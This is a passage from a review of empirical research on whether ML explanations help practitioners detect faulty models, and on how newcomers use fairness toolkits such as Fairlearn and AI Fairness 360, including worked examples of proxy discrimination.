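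Baghele planted the same kind of missing-values fault. For 10% of the people who had repaid, he replaced the average age of their credit accounts with the mean, 78 months. Nine of his ten participants noticed the resulting spike, compared with four of eleven in the original study. Even with such small groups, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The data may have helped, because these participants worked with financial records and had less reason to accept an odd pattern in them. Thinking aloud may also have raised the count, since a passing remark about a strange jump counted as noticing it.

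The less visible faults were as hard to find as before. One participant noticed the duplicate categories, two noticed the redundant features and one noticed the arbitrary groupings. On average, participants found about two of the seven problems Baghele included.

The bank's data scientists were also more sceptical. On average, they rated their confidence in their understanding at 4.91 out of 7 and their willingness to deploy the model at 2.85. Their reasons included the model's low accuracy, unclear explanations and missing information about how the features were correlated. Some wanted to ask business colleagues whether the explanations made sense. None of them trusted a tool because it was popular. Anyone would be more reluctant to deploy a less accurate model, so the low rating does not necessarily mean that bank employees read plots more carefully.

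Baghele found no strong signs of misuse but a lot of disuse, in which he included noticing something odd and not investigating it. One participant using the GAM remarked on the jump at the peak and asked why it happened, but still said that the plot made sense and gave both confidence ratings a 7. Baghele classified this as disuse. Kaur and colleagues had classified much the same reaction as misuse in the original study, where the participant accepted the spike at 38 without knowing the reason for it. The behavior observed in the two studies therefore differs less than the labels imply.

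## Do explanations help practitioners find a faulty model, and why do they accept poor ones?

A practitioner who misreads a plot can still catch a fault, for instance by noticing a strange spike and rechecking the data. Image classifiers are well suited to testing whether explanations help people catch faults, because researchers can plant a fault at a known place in the image and check whether an explanation highlights it.

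### A fault that only the heatmap shows

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning.

The models sorted photographs of dogs into ten breeds. Participants rated one sound model and four faulty conditions:

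- **Random labels:** the researchers trained the model on photographs with randomly assigned breeds.
- **Reset layer:** they replaced the weights of the model's last layer with untrained ones.
- **Unfamiliar breeds:** they gave a sound model dogs of breeds it had never seen.
- **Backgrounds:** they pasted every dog of a breed onto the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle, so that the model could learn the background instead of the dog.

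The background is a spurious signal, a detail that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with it.

Participants saw each photograph, the predicted breed and a heatmap marking the pixels that most influenced the prediction. The heatmaps came from one of three methods. Gradient measures how much the model's score for the predicted breed would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages that measurement over noisy copies of the photograph, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Participants then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

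The testers firmly rejected the first three faulty conditions, mostly because the breed names were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap.

The background model is the more informative case because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs. It could name the breeds correctly by relying on the backgrounds, so the heatmap was the main clue that something was wrong.

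| Heatmap method | Mean rating, sound model | Mean rating, background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants failed to identify defective models from the heatmaps. The Integrated Gradients results support this, since the faulty model got the slightly higher rating. The conclusion is too strong for the other two methods, where ratings fell by 1.5 and 1.8 points and most participants objected that the heatmap did not highlight what they expected. Still, participants rejected the background model less clearly than the models with wrong labels, and some recommended it. Nobody rated the models without seeing heatmaps, so the odd-looking photographs may have caused some of the drop.

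The researchers also checked by computer whether the heatmaps contained the information a tester would need. They trained a model on images of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo, and compared its heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the background. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0, the more lenient version of this comparison gave 0.88 for LIME and 0.78 for SHAP, so both methods showed the model's reliance on the background. The heatmaps were much less useful for finding mislabelled training photographs. All the methods gave a mislabelled photograph nearly the same heatmap as they would have with the correct label, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99, so even a careful tester would find little evidence of labelling errors in them.

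### Faults that users expect and faults that they don't

The background test was easier than real work in one respect, because every heatmap showed a photograph that contained the spurious signal. At work, a practitioner may not know which signal to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by recognizing a hospital's tag in the image. She can see the tag in a heatmap only if she opens an X-ray that has one.

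They built models with this kind of fault, using a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as the signal. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images and counted how often the prediction changed. For a signal *c* that accompanies class *j*, the score is

$$\text{score}=P\bigl(f(x\text{ with }c)=j \mid f(x)\neq j\bigr)$$

If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children makes the model classify 90 of them as pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if its score was below 0.10.

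They then recruited 200 people to rate dog-breed models for deployment on the same five-point scale. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and said nothing to the other. Some participants saw only predictions. The others also saw one of three explanations:

- **SmoothGrad** heatmaps.
- **TCAV**, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test for a hospital tag, the user collects images with tags, and the software works out how the model represents them internally and how sensitive the class score is to that representation.
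- **Training-image ranking**, which lists the training images that most affected a prediction.

| Median rating | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, and only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but do not reliably raise one.

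The results in the table are slightly more favorable to explanations than that. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, while people who saw any of the explanations gave it 3 or less. But a one-point difference between medians means little here, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model a point higher than the sound one, with no information that could justify the difference. The training-image ranking also lowered ratings of the sound model, so it seems to have made people doubtful without helping them tell the models apart.

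One reason a warning did not help the people with heatmaps may be that SmoothGrad highlights a tag even when the model ignores it. In the computer tests on dog photographs with a tag, heatmaps from the faulty model had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map that marked only the tag, compared with 0.73 for the sound model. Someone who looked for the tag would have found it highlighted in both.

Although the paper describes its participants as practitioners, only 51 of the 200 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. The ratings combine all 200, and specialists might have done better, so the result is weak evidence about data scientists, though stronger evidence about the explanations.

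*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a partly opposing view. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a way to score and compare all types of explanation on this task. The earlier results give the claim some support. On X-rays without a tag, heatmaps from the faulty and sound models did differ, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four heatmap methods, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. But a practitioner with one model and no sound copy to compare it with would have trouble recognizing the difference, let alone tracing it to a tag that isn't in the image.

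Plots for tabular data can avoid this problem. A curve for age covers every age in the data, including a faulty value that nobody thought to check, whereas a heatmap covers only one image. That may be why nine of Baghele's ten participants noticed the planted spike without being warned. But only one noticed the duplicate categories, which were also on the plot, so displaying an unexpected fault does not ensure that people will notice it.

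### Fraud analysts and real transactions

Explanations are also given to people who judge individual cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations improved the decisions of three professional fraud analysts, using 1,300 real orders from an online retailer. The analysts used a model they had not built, and their job was to catch fraudulent orders rather than faults in the model, so the study does not directly test whether explanations help with debugging.

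The retailer's model was unsure about all the orders, and the researchers selected them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first reviewed 200 orders using only the transaction details and then 200 with the model's risk score added. In the last stage, they reviewed 300 orders with each of three explanation methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which works only with tree-based models. Each explanation listed the six features that had contributed most to the score.

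The analysts were most accurate, at 62%, with the transaction details alone. Adding the score saved them time but reduced their accuracy to 51%, about the level of chance. Adding explanations raised it to between 57% and 60%. That gain was not statistically significant, but the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 15 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of six or eight points.

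In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, under conditions closer to the analysts' work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, used 500 orders per condition and let the analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of nonsense explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

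Accuracy is a poor measure under these conditions, because an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud. The researchers therefore calculated the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300 and blocking a legitimate one costs $80. The $80 is the expected loss from a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 in future business.

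| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
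| With irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations slowed them down and did not detectably improve any measure of their decisions. Decisions were about as good with nonsense explanations as with real ones.

The score had opposite effects in the two experiments, which is a reason not to generalize from either. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have done badly in 2021 because they were used to fraud being rare, and half the orders were fraudulent. The order of the explanations may also have skewed the comparison with nonsense. The analysts saw the SHAP explanations first and the nonsense last, and by then they may have learned to ignore explanations altogether. The researchers could not vary the order between groups because they had only three analysts.

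In an earlier hospital study, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than without either. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, nobody in that study saw the model's predictions without the explanations, so the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions.

### When two explanations conflict

A practitioner who doubts one explanation might check it with a second method, but the two often disagree. Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. This figure does not measure what share of their explanations conflicted.

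Disagreement can mean several things. Suppose two methods explain why a model refused someone a loan:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income | Missed payments |
| 2 | Existing debt | Existing debt |
| 3 | Missed payments | Postcode |
| 4 | Age of account | Income |
| 5 | Education | Savings |

The two lists share income, existing debt and missed payments, so the overlap of the top five is 3/5, or 60%. Only existing debt has the same rank in both, so agreement on position is 1/5, or 20%. Someone who reads only the first line of each list would see no agreement. Two methods can also list the same feature but give opposite results for whether it raised or lowered the score.

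The difference could matter to the applicant because only method B lists the postcode, which might be a proxy for ethnicity. An auditor who ran only method A would not see it among the main reasons.

Jesus and colleagues measured how much the methods' explanations overlapped on their fraud orders, where each method picked six of 111 features. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which were explaining the same tree-based model, shared 53% of their features on average, or about three of the six. That is far more than the 5% expected if both picked at random, but about half of each explanation still differed. LIME's explanations varied the least from order to order. It used only 34 features over the whole experiment, and one of them appeared in 90% of its explanations.

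LIME and SHAP can rank features differently without either having malfunctioned, because they calculate a feature's contribution differently and so answer somewhat different questions. A practitioner who knew which question mattered could choose between them on that basis, but Krishna and colleagues found that data scientists often resolved the conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) summarizes Krishna and colleagues as arguing that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust.

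Choosing the explanation that makes more sense is a poor way to find faults, because a faulty model may rely on factors that look strange. If the loan model did rely on postcode, a practitioner who chose this way would discard the explanation that revealed it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with developers setting the amount of disagreement. This would spare practitioners from having to choose between conflicting explanations. But two methods can agree and both be misleading, so greater agreement would not by itself make the explanations more accurate.

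### Bounded rationality and other causes of over-trust

Users sometimes miss a fault for reasons unrelated to their judgement. The researchers measured the heatmaps for mislabelled photographs directly and found that they hardly differed from the correct ones. In other cases, such as the spike at age 38, users missed the fault even though the evidence was visible, and these failures need a psychological explanation.

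In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues propose bounded rationality as a reason practitioners accept poor explanations. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people have too little time, information and attention to find the best option, so they satisfice, meaning they stop at the first option that is good enough.

To check thoroughly whether a model is sound, a data scientist would have to count the values in each column, look at individual records, retrain without suspicious records and compare subgroups. An interpretability tool produces a ranked list of features within seconds. If the model predicts income and the list has education and age at the top, as expected, the data scientist may find that good enough and skip the checks that would have found a fault. Deadlines would make stopping early even more attractive.

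If this account is right, people with a tool should spend less time on the task and learn less about the data. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues tested both predictions in a preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. Compared with those without interpretability tools, those with access to them spent about a fifth as much time and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. This is the most direct evidence that the tools can do harm, because it compares practitioners with and without them.

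The experiment tested the effect of the tools, but satisficing is an inference about the cause of that effect. Misreading the plots would also lower accuracy, even among people who examined them for a long time. People without a tool may have taken longer partly because they had to do the analysis themselves. Interactive versions of the tools, which designers often use to make people think harder, did not help. If stopping too early were the whole problem, the interactive versions should have reduced it, unless they failed to make people think harder. A firmer test would pay some participants for finding faults, or make them continue after their first answer, and see whether accuracy recovered.

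Explanations slowed the fraud analysts down, probably because they already had a quick answer in the risk score and an explanation was one more thing to read. For a data scientist facing an unfamiliar dataset, the plot can be the quick answer. Both groups could therefore be satisficing, the analysts by relying on the score and the data scientists by relying on the plot.

Explanations had to look relevant to reassure the analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' study, and the mere presence of one was not enough. Analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with only the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increase was statistically significant for the last two. With nonsense explanations, which showed random or irrelevant features, their confidence was about the same as with the score alone. Similarly, respondents to Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey were less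 confident in the model when the feature names had been rearranged.

However, looking relevant did not make an explanation useful. The analysts felt sure most often with LIME, but they also lost the most revenue with it, though the difference in revenue was not statistically significant. Although they doubted the nonsense explanations, they did not pass more orders to a senior colleague. Ratings of trust or usefulness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions.

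In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI judged robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot gave only the numbers from its internal calculations, without saying what they meant. Both groups put unwarranted faith in these numbers, but for different reasons. People with an AI background tended to associate numbers with logical reasoning and thought the numbers could be useful for debugging, even when they could not interpret them. People without one tended to take the numbers as a sign of intelligence.

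The first reaction resembles that of the data scientist who did not fully understand SHAP values but assumed they must show something useful. Training may teach people to look for answers in numbers, and so make them less suspicious of numbers they can't read. But Ehsan and colleagues could not assign backgrounds at random, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age or education. Their study shows that both groups over-trusted the numbers, but the reasons come from the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote.

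### How lay participants compare

Experiments with the general public can be much larger, and they show whether non-specialists share these reactions. In a series of experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either all of its workings or only its output.

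People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. Random assignment supports the finding that showing the workings hurt error detection. The researchers' best guess at the reason is information overload, with participants who were busy following the arithmetic paying less attention to whether an apartment was unusual.

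This is the closest lay counterpart to the result with 119 practitioners, since both groups did worse when they had more to look at. The proposed mechanisms are nearly opposite, though, because overloaded people give a display too much attention, while people who satisfice look at it briefly and move on. The practitioners' short working times fit satisficing better, but they are no reason to assume that specialists and the public fail in the same way.

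In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) gave lay participants a task closer to finding a faulty model. They trained one model on Airbnb prices in New York and another on prices in Los Angeles, then showed 796 online workers explanations of both models' predictions for New York listings. The workers had to pick the model that would be more accurate in New York. As a placebo, some workers saw explanations with random numbers.

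In one version of the data, with 19 numeric features, SHAP users chose correctly 53% of the time and the placebo group 50%. In another, which added several mostly categorical features, the figures were 70% and 60%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group reached 60%, despite explanations that contained no information, because people chose the model with the smaller displayed error, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. If the researchers had compared SHAP with random guessing, they would have measured a gain of 20 percentage points, twice its gain over the placebo.

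The remaining ten points are some of the better evidence that SHAP can help a person choose between models. But the benefit depended on the data, and a form of linear regression, one of the supposedly simpler alternatives, did worse than the placebo on the same version. The workers were also comparing two models side by side, which a practitioner with only one model cannot do.

### How much evidence from practitioners is there?

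Experiments with working practitioners are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of industry practitioners from 2019 to August 2025, on topics including fairness, interpretability and safety. It excluded studies with only students, crowdworkers or end users. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only three used contextual inquiry and two were controlled experiments.

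Newer work has so far mostly qualified the older results rather than overturned them. In the second fraud study, the apparent accuracy benefit of explanations disappeared. The experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues measured over-reliance among practitioners, which had previously only been suspected. In a small 2026 comparison by Naqvi and colleagues, novices read SHAP plots about as well as experts. This is consistent with Ehsan and colleagues' conclusion that expertise offers limited protection, but the comparison tested whether people could read the plots, not whether they would catch a faulty model.

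## What do practitioners do when they first use a fairness toolkit?

Users of fairness toolkits choose the groups, metric and remedy themselves. Deng and colleagues used think-aloud sessions to study how eleven industry practitioners who had never used a fairness toolkit made these choices.

The task was to predict which school students should receive extra tutoring. The participants had built a model from student records beforehand so they could concentrate on fairness during the session. They spent an hour with Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. To find out whether the results applied more widely, the researchers also ran an anonymous online survey. At least 56 people answered part of it.

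### What the eleven participants did

| Behaviour | Participants |
|---|---|
| Took sex to be a sensitive feature | 9 of 11 |
| Dropped sensitive features | 7 of 11 |
| Considered proxies after dropping sensitive features | 0 of 7 |
| Turned a regression problem into classification because the toolkits supported it better | 5 of 7 |

Most participants also copied code from toy examples. Some percentages in the paper do not match its counts, so the counts are safer to use.

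Eleven people are too few to show much about how common each behaviour is. Even if they had been a random sample, seven of eleven dropping sensitive features would be compatible with a rate among practitioners of anywhere from about 31% to 89%. The finding that none of those seven considered proxies is more informative. If a third of practitioners who drop sensitive features did consider proxies, there would be only about a 6% chance that nobody in a random group of seven did.

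### Why dropping a feature can fail

Removing sex from a model in the hope that it will treat girls and boys alike is called fairness through unawareness. The idea is easy to understand, and the seven participants were following a common professional habit in using it. In *A Framework for Fairness*, a review of fairness software and its users' needs, Richardson and Gilbert (2021) describe the use of sensitive attributes in models as a well-known taboo in data science. They add that some regulations prohibit organizations from accessing such data at all.

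Dropping the sensitive column fails when another column carries some of the same information. Suppose a school has 100 girls and 100 boys, and 80% of the girls but only 20% of the boys attend an after-school club. If a model doesn't use sex as an input but selects only non-members for tutoring, it selects 20% of the girls and 80% of the boys, a disparate-impact ratio of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.

A model can arrive at this rule without anyone intending it. Suppose that teachers used to refer 60% of boys and 20% of girls for tutoring, and that club membership made no difference to their decisions. The school's records would then look like this:

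| | Girls referred | Boys referred | All referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club members | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28 of 100 |
| Non-members | 4 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 52 of 100 |

A model trained on both sex and club membership would give club membership no weight, because girls have a 20% chance of referral and boys a 60% chance whether or not they are members. If it selected everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, it would select every boy and no girls. Once the practitioner drops sex, the model uses club membership as a stand-in for it. It predicts a 52% chance of referral for non-members and 28% for members, so it selects all the non-members.

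Dropping sex reduced the difference between the selection rates from 100 percentage points to 60. But a practitioner who stopped there would have a model that still selects boys four times as often as girls, even though it has no column labelled "sex".

The size of the gap follows a simple rule. If the model selects a share *a* of non-members and a share *b* of members, and if shares *p*_G of girls and *p*_B of boys attend the club, then

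$$\text{boys' selection rate}-\text{girls' selection rate}=(a-b)(p_G-p_B)$$

In the example, the gap is (1 − 0)(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. It disappears only if the model treats members and non-members alike or if girls and boys are equally likely to attend, and dropping the sex column doesn't guarantee either condition.

Real datasets have many columns, and weak proxies can combine into a strong one. Guessing a student's sex from club membership alone would be right 80% of the time. Suppose a second column has the same 80/20 split and is independent of club membership within each sex. A student with both characteristics is then a girl with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%.

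Whether this gap is unfair depends on who needs tutoring. If girls and boys need it equally often, and need has nothing to do with the club, the model selects 20% of the girls who need help and 80% of the boys who do. If the students who need help are exactly those who don't attend the club, the same selections are all correct. The practitioner can't tell these cases apart without asking what club membership stands for, and none of the seven asked.

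Richardson and Gilbert describe what they call the first recorded instance of algorithmic bias. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used an algorithm for the first screening of applicants. The algorithm gave weight to names and places of birth, and it penalized applicants whose names did not sound Caucasian. Its developers had found that it agreed with human decisions 90–95% of the time, which the school's review board treated as evidence against bias. But if the human decisions were biased, an algorithm that had learned the bias would also agree with them closely. The commission that investigated racial discrimination in Britain confirmed the claims of bias.

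### Checks that miss a proxy

Some ways of checking a model would falsely reassure someone who had dropped the sensitive feature. Google's What-If Tool, for example, lets users edit a person's data and see whether the prediction changes. If sex is not one of the model's inputs, changing a girl's record to a boy's will never affect the prediction, even if the model selects boys four times as often. A SHAP plot would not list sex either. To find the disparity by editing records, the user would have to already suspect that club membership mattered and change that instead.

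Comparing selection rates between girls and boys would reveal the gap immediately, but the software needs data on each student's sex to do this, even though the model does not. A practitioner should therefore remove the column from the model's inputs but keep it for the audit. Someone who deletes it from the dataset altogether can no longer calculate the metrics the toolkit was built for. Richardson and Gilbert similarly argue that regulatory limits on access to sensitive data can prevent its misuse but can also prevent organizations from identifying and correcting proxies.

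Fairlearn's linear transformation addresses proxies directly by removing the correlation between a sensitive feature and the other columns. In the school example, club membership is initially coded as 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and it averages 0.8 for girls and 0.2 for boys. The method subtracts 0.3 from every girl's value and adds 0.3 to every boy's, so both groups average 0.5.

| Value after the transformation | Girls | Boys |
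|---|---|---|
| Club members | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Non-members | −0.3 | 0.3 |

If the practitioner retrains a linear model on the new column, the model finds no relationship with past referrals and predicts 40% for everyone. But a decision tree can separate the four values, two of which belong only to girls and two only to boys, so it can identify every student's sex. With enough branches, it would again select every boy and no girls, a worse result than dropping the column. The practitioner has to know which kind of model the method suits and recalculate the metrics afterwards.

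### Changing the problem to suit the toolkit

Five of seven participants in the study by Deng and colleagues turned a regression problem (predicting a quantity, such as a student's grade) into a classification problem (predicting a category, such as pass or fail) because the toolkits supported classification better.

This can change the answer to the fairness question. Suppose a model predicts the following grades out of 20 for eight students, and the school offers tutoring to anyone below a cut-off.

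| | Predicted grades | Average | Selected with a cut-off of 10 | Selected with a cut-off of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 9.5, 9.5, 12, 12 | 10.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Boys | 4, 4, 12, 12 | 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The selection rates are equal with a cut-off of 10 but differ by 50 percentage points with a cut-off of 9, although the model's predictions are the same. Someone who picked 10 because it was a round number might conclude that the model treated girls and boys equally. The categories also don't show how far each student is from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10, a boy with a predicted grade of 4 is in the same category as a girl with 9.5, although he probably needs more help.

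Converting the problem may have been reasonable. The school must eventually turn grades into yes-or-no decisions about tutoring. If the practitioner uses the school's cut-off, classification metrics describe those decisions better than an average error in grades would. The participants' reason for converting is more worrying, because the toolkit's coverage is no guide to which version of the problem matters to the school.

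The toolkits did allow some work on regression. Fairlearn can compare a regression model's prediction errors between groups, and one of its reduction methods can limit the average error in each group. But a newcomer with an hour will probably follow the best-documented route, which is classification. The preference for classification extends beyond these two toolkits. In their review, Richardson and Gilbert describe Aequitas, an audit toolkit from the University of Chicago, as built for classification models. Google's Fairness Indicators handles classification into two or more categories, while the What-If Tool accepts both regression and yes-or-no classification.

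### Copying the examples

Most programmers learn a library by copying a working example and changing it. This is safe enough for many libraries, because the program stops with an error message if, for example, the copied code expects a column that doesn't exist. Fairness code also contains assumptions about what the data mean, which the software can't check.

AI Fairness 360 needs the user to say which group is privileged and which outcome is favourable. In an example about loans, the favourable outcome is obviously getting the loan. In the school task, it is less clear, because a prediction that a student will do badly is bad news but also gets the student a tutor.

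Suppose a practitioner copies code that treats a good predicted grade as the favourable outcome and applies it to the club model. The model predicts good grades for 80% of girls and 20% of boys, so the disparate-impact ratio for girls is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. If the favourable outcome is tutoring, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Under a common rule of thumb from US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The copied code would therefore pass a model that denies tutoring to most girls, and it would run without an error.

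This case is hypothetical, and copying code does not mean that someone has misunderstood it. But if most newcomers start from the toolkit's examples, those examples influence their analyses at least as much as the documentation does. Teaching examples tend to come with a clean dataset, an obvious sensitive feature and a suitable metric already chosen, so users can complete them without practising the decisions they will face with their own data.

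### What practitioners report about the toolkits

A year before the think-aloud study, Lee and Singh published a comparison between what practitioners needed and what six open-source fairness toolkits offered. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) names AI Fairness 360 and the What-If Tool among the six. Thirunahari describes Lee and Singh's method in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, a slide presentation named after their paper. They used a focus group to identify well-known toolkits and compared the features of the six they selected. They then interviewed practitioners with experience of fairness problems about the ideal toolkit and how close each of the six came to it. Finally, they surveyed more people to check the results.

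The gaps they found fall into three areas:

- **Ease of use.** Toolkits were hard to learn and gave little guidance on choosing a metric. Some overwhelmed users with information, while others oversimplified complex results. Practitioners also had trouble finding a suitable toolkit and explaining its results to non-technical colleagues.
- **Features.** Toolkits covered only part of the process of building a model and provided limited information about possible remedies.
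- **Fit.** Practitioners found it difficult to adapt toolkits to their own use case or connect them to an existing system.

The complaints about too much and too little information show why better displays are hard to design. Aequitas, as Richardson and Gilbert describe it, can colour groups according to whether a disparity passes a set threshold for "fair" or "unfair". This is easy to read, but the colour depends on the metric. With a threshold of 0.8, the model in the earlier job-interview example would look unfair on selection rates (a ratio of 0.50) and fair on equal opportunity (0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89). Showing only one of these metrics would hide a disagreement the practitioner needs to know about, but showing every metric would leave a newcomer with more than 70 results to interpret.

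Researchers have compiled lists to help practitioners find a toolkit. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of methods for finding unfairness in software, cites Lee and Singh on the steep learning curve and lack of guidance, and responds with a table of 41 open-source tools. But a long list can go out of date quickly. Of the 62 fairness repositories Mim (2025) collected in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, only 20 were actively maintained, judging by recent activity such as code changes and resolved issues. A newcomer who picks a project from a list and copies its examples could easily end up with abandoned code.

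*Towards Fairness in Practice* (Richardson et al., 2021) came closer to observing actual use. The researchers had 20 machine-learning practitioners use fairness toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario, then surveyed and interviewed them. The toolkits strongly affected the participants' decisions, but the researchers concluded that the design and presentation of fairness results needed much improvement. They used the feedback to create a rubric for evaluating toolkits.

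A toolkit's strong effect on decisions is good only if its results deserve that much weight. If a practitioner has set the wrong outcome as favourable, a persuasive toolkit makes matters worse. Lee and Singh, quoted by Thirunahari, similarly warn that a poorly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms".

The influence of fairness results also contrasts with the survey by Kaur and colleagues, in which nonsensical interpretability plots had no detectable effect on respondents' willingness to deploy a model. One possible reason is that a fairness metric is easier to act on. It is a single number, and a large gap suggests a problem, while a plot of SHAP values doesn't point to a particular decision. The studies differed in too many other ways to test this explanation.

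### Do practitioners know the metrics?

More recent work gives some support to the complaint about choosing metrics. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (2025) reports interviews with 11 practitioners who worked on recommender systems at several large technology companies. They relied on intuitive metrics rather than academic ones, and they preferred to correct for several kinds of bias at once instead of using traditional methods based on demographic groups.

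This does not show that they lacked knowledge, because nobody tested whether they could define or calculate the academic metrics. They may have known the metrics and found them unsuitable. The standard metrics mostly concern yes-or-no decisions about people, whereas a recommender system produces a ranked list for each user. It is not obvious whether a song in fortieth place counts as "selected", or whether the relevant group is the listeners or the musicians.

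Practitioners at Spotify had similar difficulty. Spotify's *Lessons Learned from Algorithmic Impact Assessments in Practice* describes how its researchers and product teams evaluated which fairness toolkits could work with its recommendation systems, and concluded that the toolkits needed continued work to be effective in practice. Spotify gives no details of the tests, so its account is weak evidence about any particular toolkit, but it does show that even a company with its own fairness researchers could not simply install one and use it.

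Training could help practitioners who do not understand the metrics, but it would do little for those who understand them and need metrics for ranked lists. A study could test which problem practitioners have by giving them a yes-or-no decision, for which the standard metrics are suitable, and asking them to choose a metric and justify the choice.

### What watching people adds

The three main studies collected different kinds of evidence about the same problem.

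| Study | What participants did | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Singh | Discussed their needs and assessed toolkits | Opinions and reported experience |
| Richardson and colleagues | Made decisions with toolkits in a simulated scenario | Survey and interview answers |
| Deng and colleagues | Applied two toolkits to a prepared model | Actions and spoken thoughts, followed by a survey |

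All three conclude that a library with the right algorithms is not enough, and that practitioners need more help using the algorithms and interpreting the results. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee and Singh also co-authored the think-aloud study. Still, the conclusion held across different methods, and for both newcomers to the toolkits and people who had already dealt with fairness problems at work.

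Only the think-aloud study could show that participants failed to consider proxies, because people in an interview can't report a step that never occurred to them. If an interviewer asked about proxies directly, the question would introduce the idea, and many people would then say that they usually consider them.

Lee and Singh's participants said that toolkits were hard to adapt to their use cases. In the think-aloud study, most participants with a regression problem changed the problem to fit the toolkit instead of giving up on the toolkit or writing their own code. This response is harder to detect because the practitioner still produces a complete fairness analysis with plausible numbers. A manager who sees only the final report may not know that the original question was different.

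Richardson and colleagues' scenario could have exposed the same errors, since their participants also used toolkits. But they relied on survey and interview data, which are better for learning what people thought of the results than for showing whether the analysis was sound.

### Would practitioners do better with more time?

The think-aloud study may understate how well practitioners use fairness toolkits, because participants had only one hour for two unfamiliar libraries. Given a week, they might have read the documentation, asked a colleague and come across the problem of proxies.

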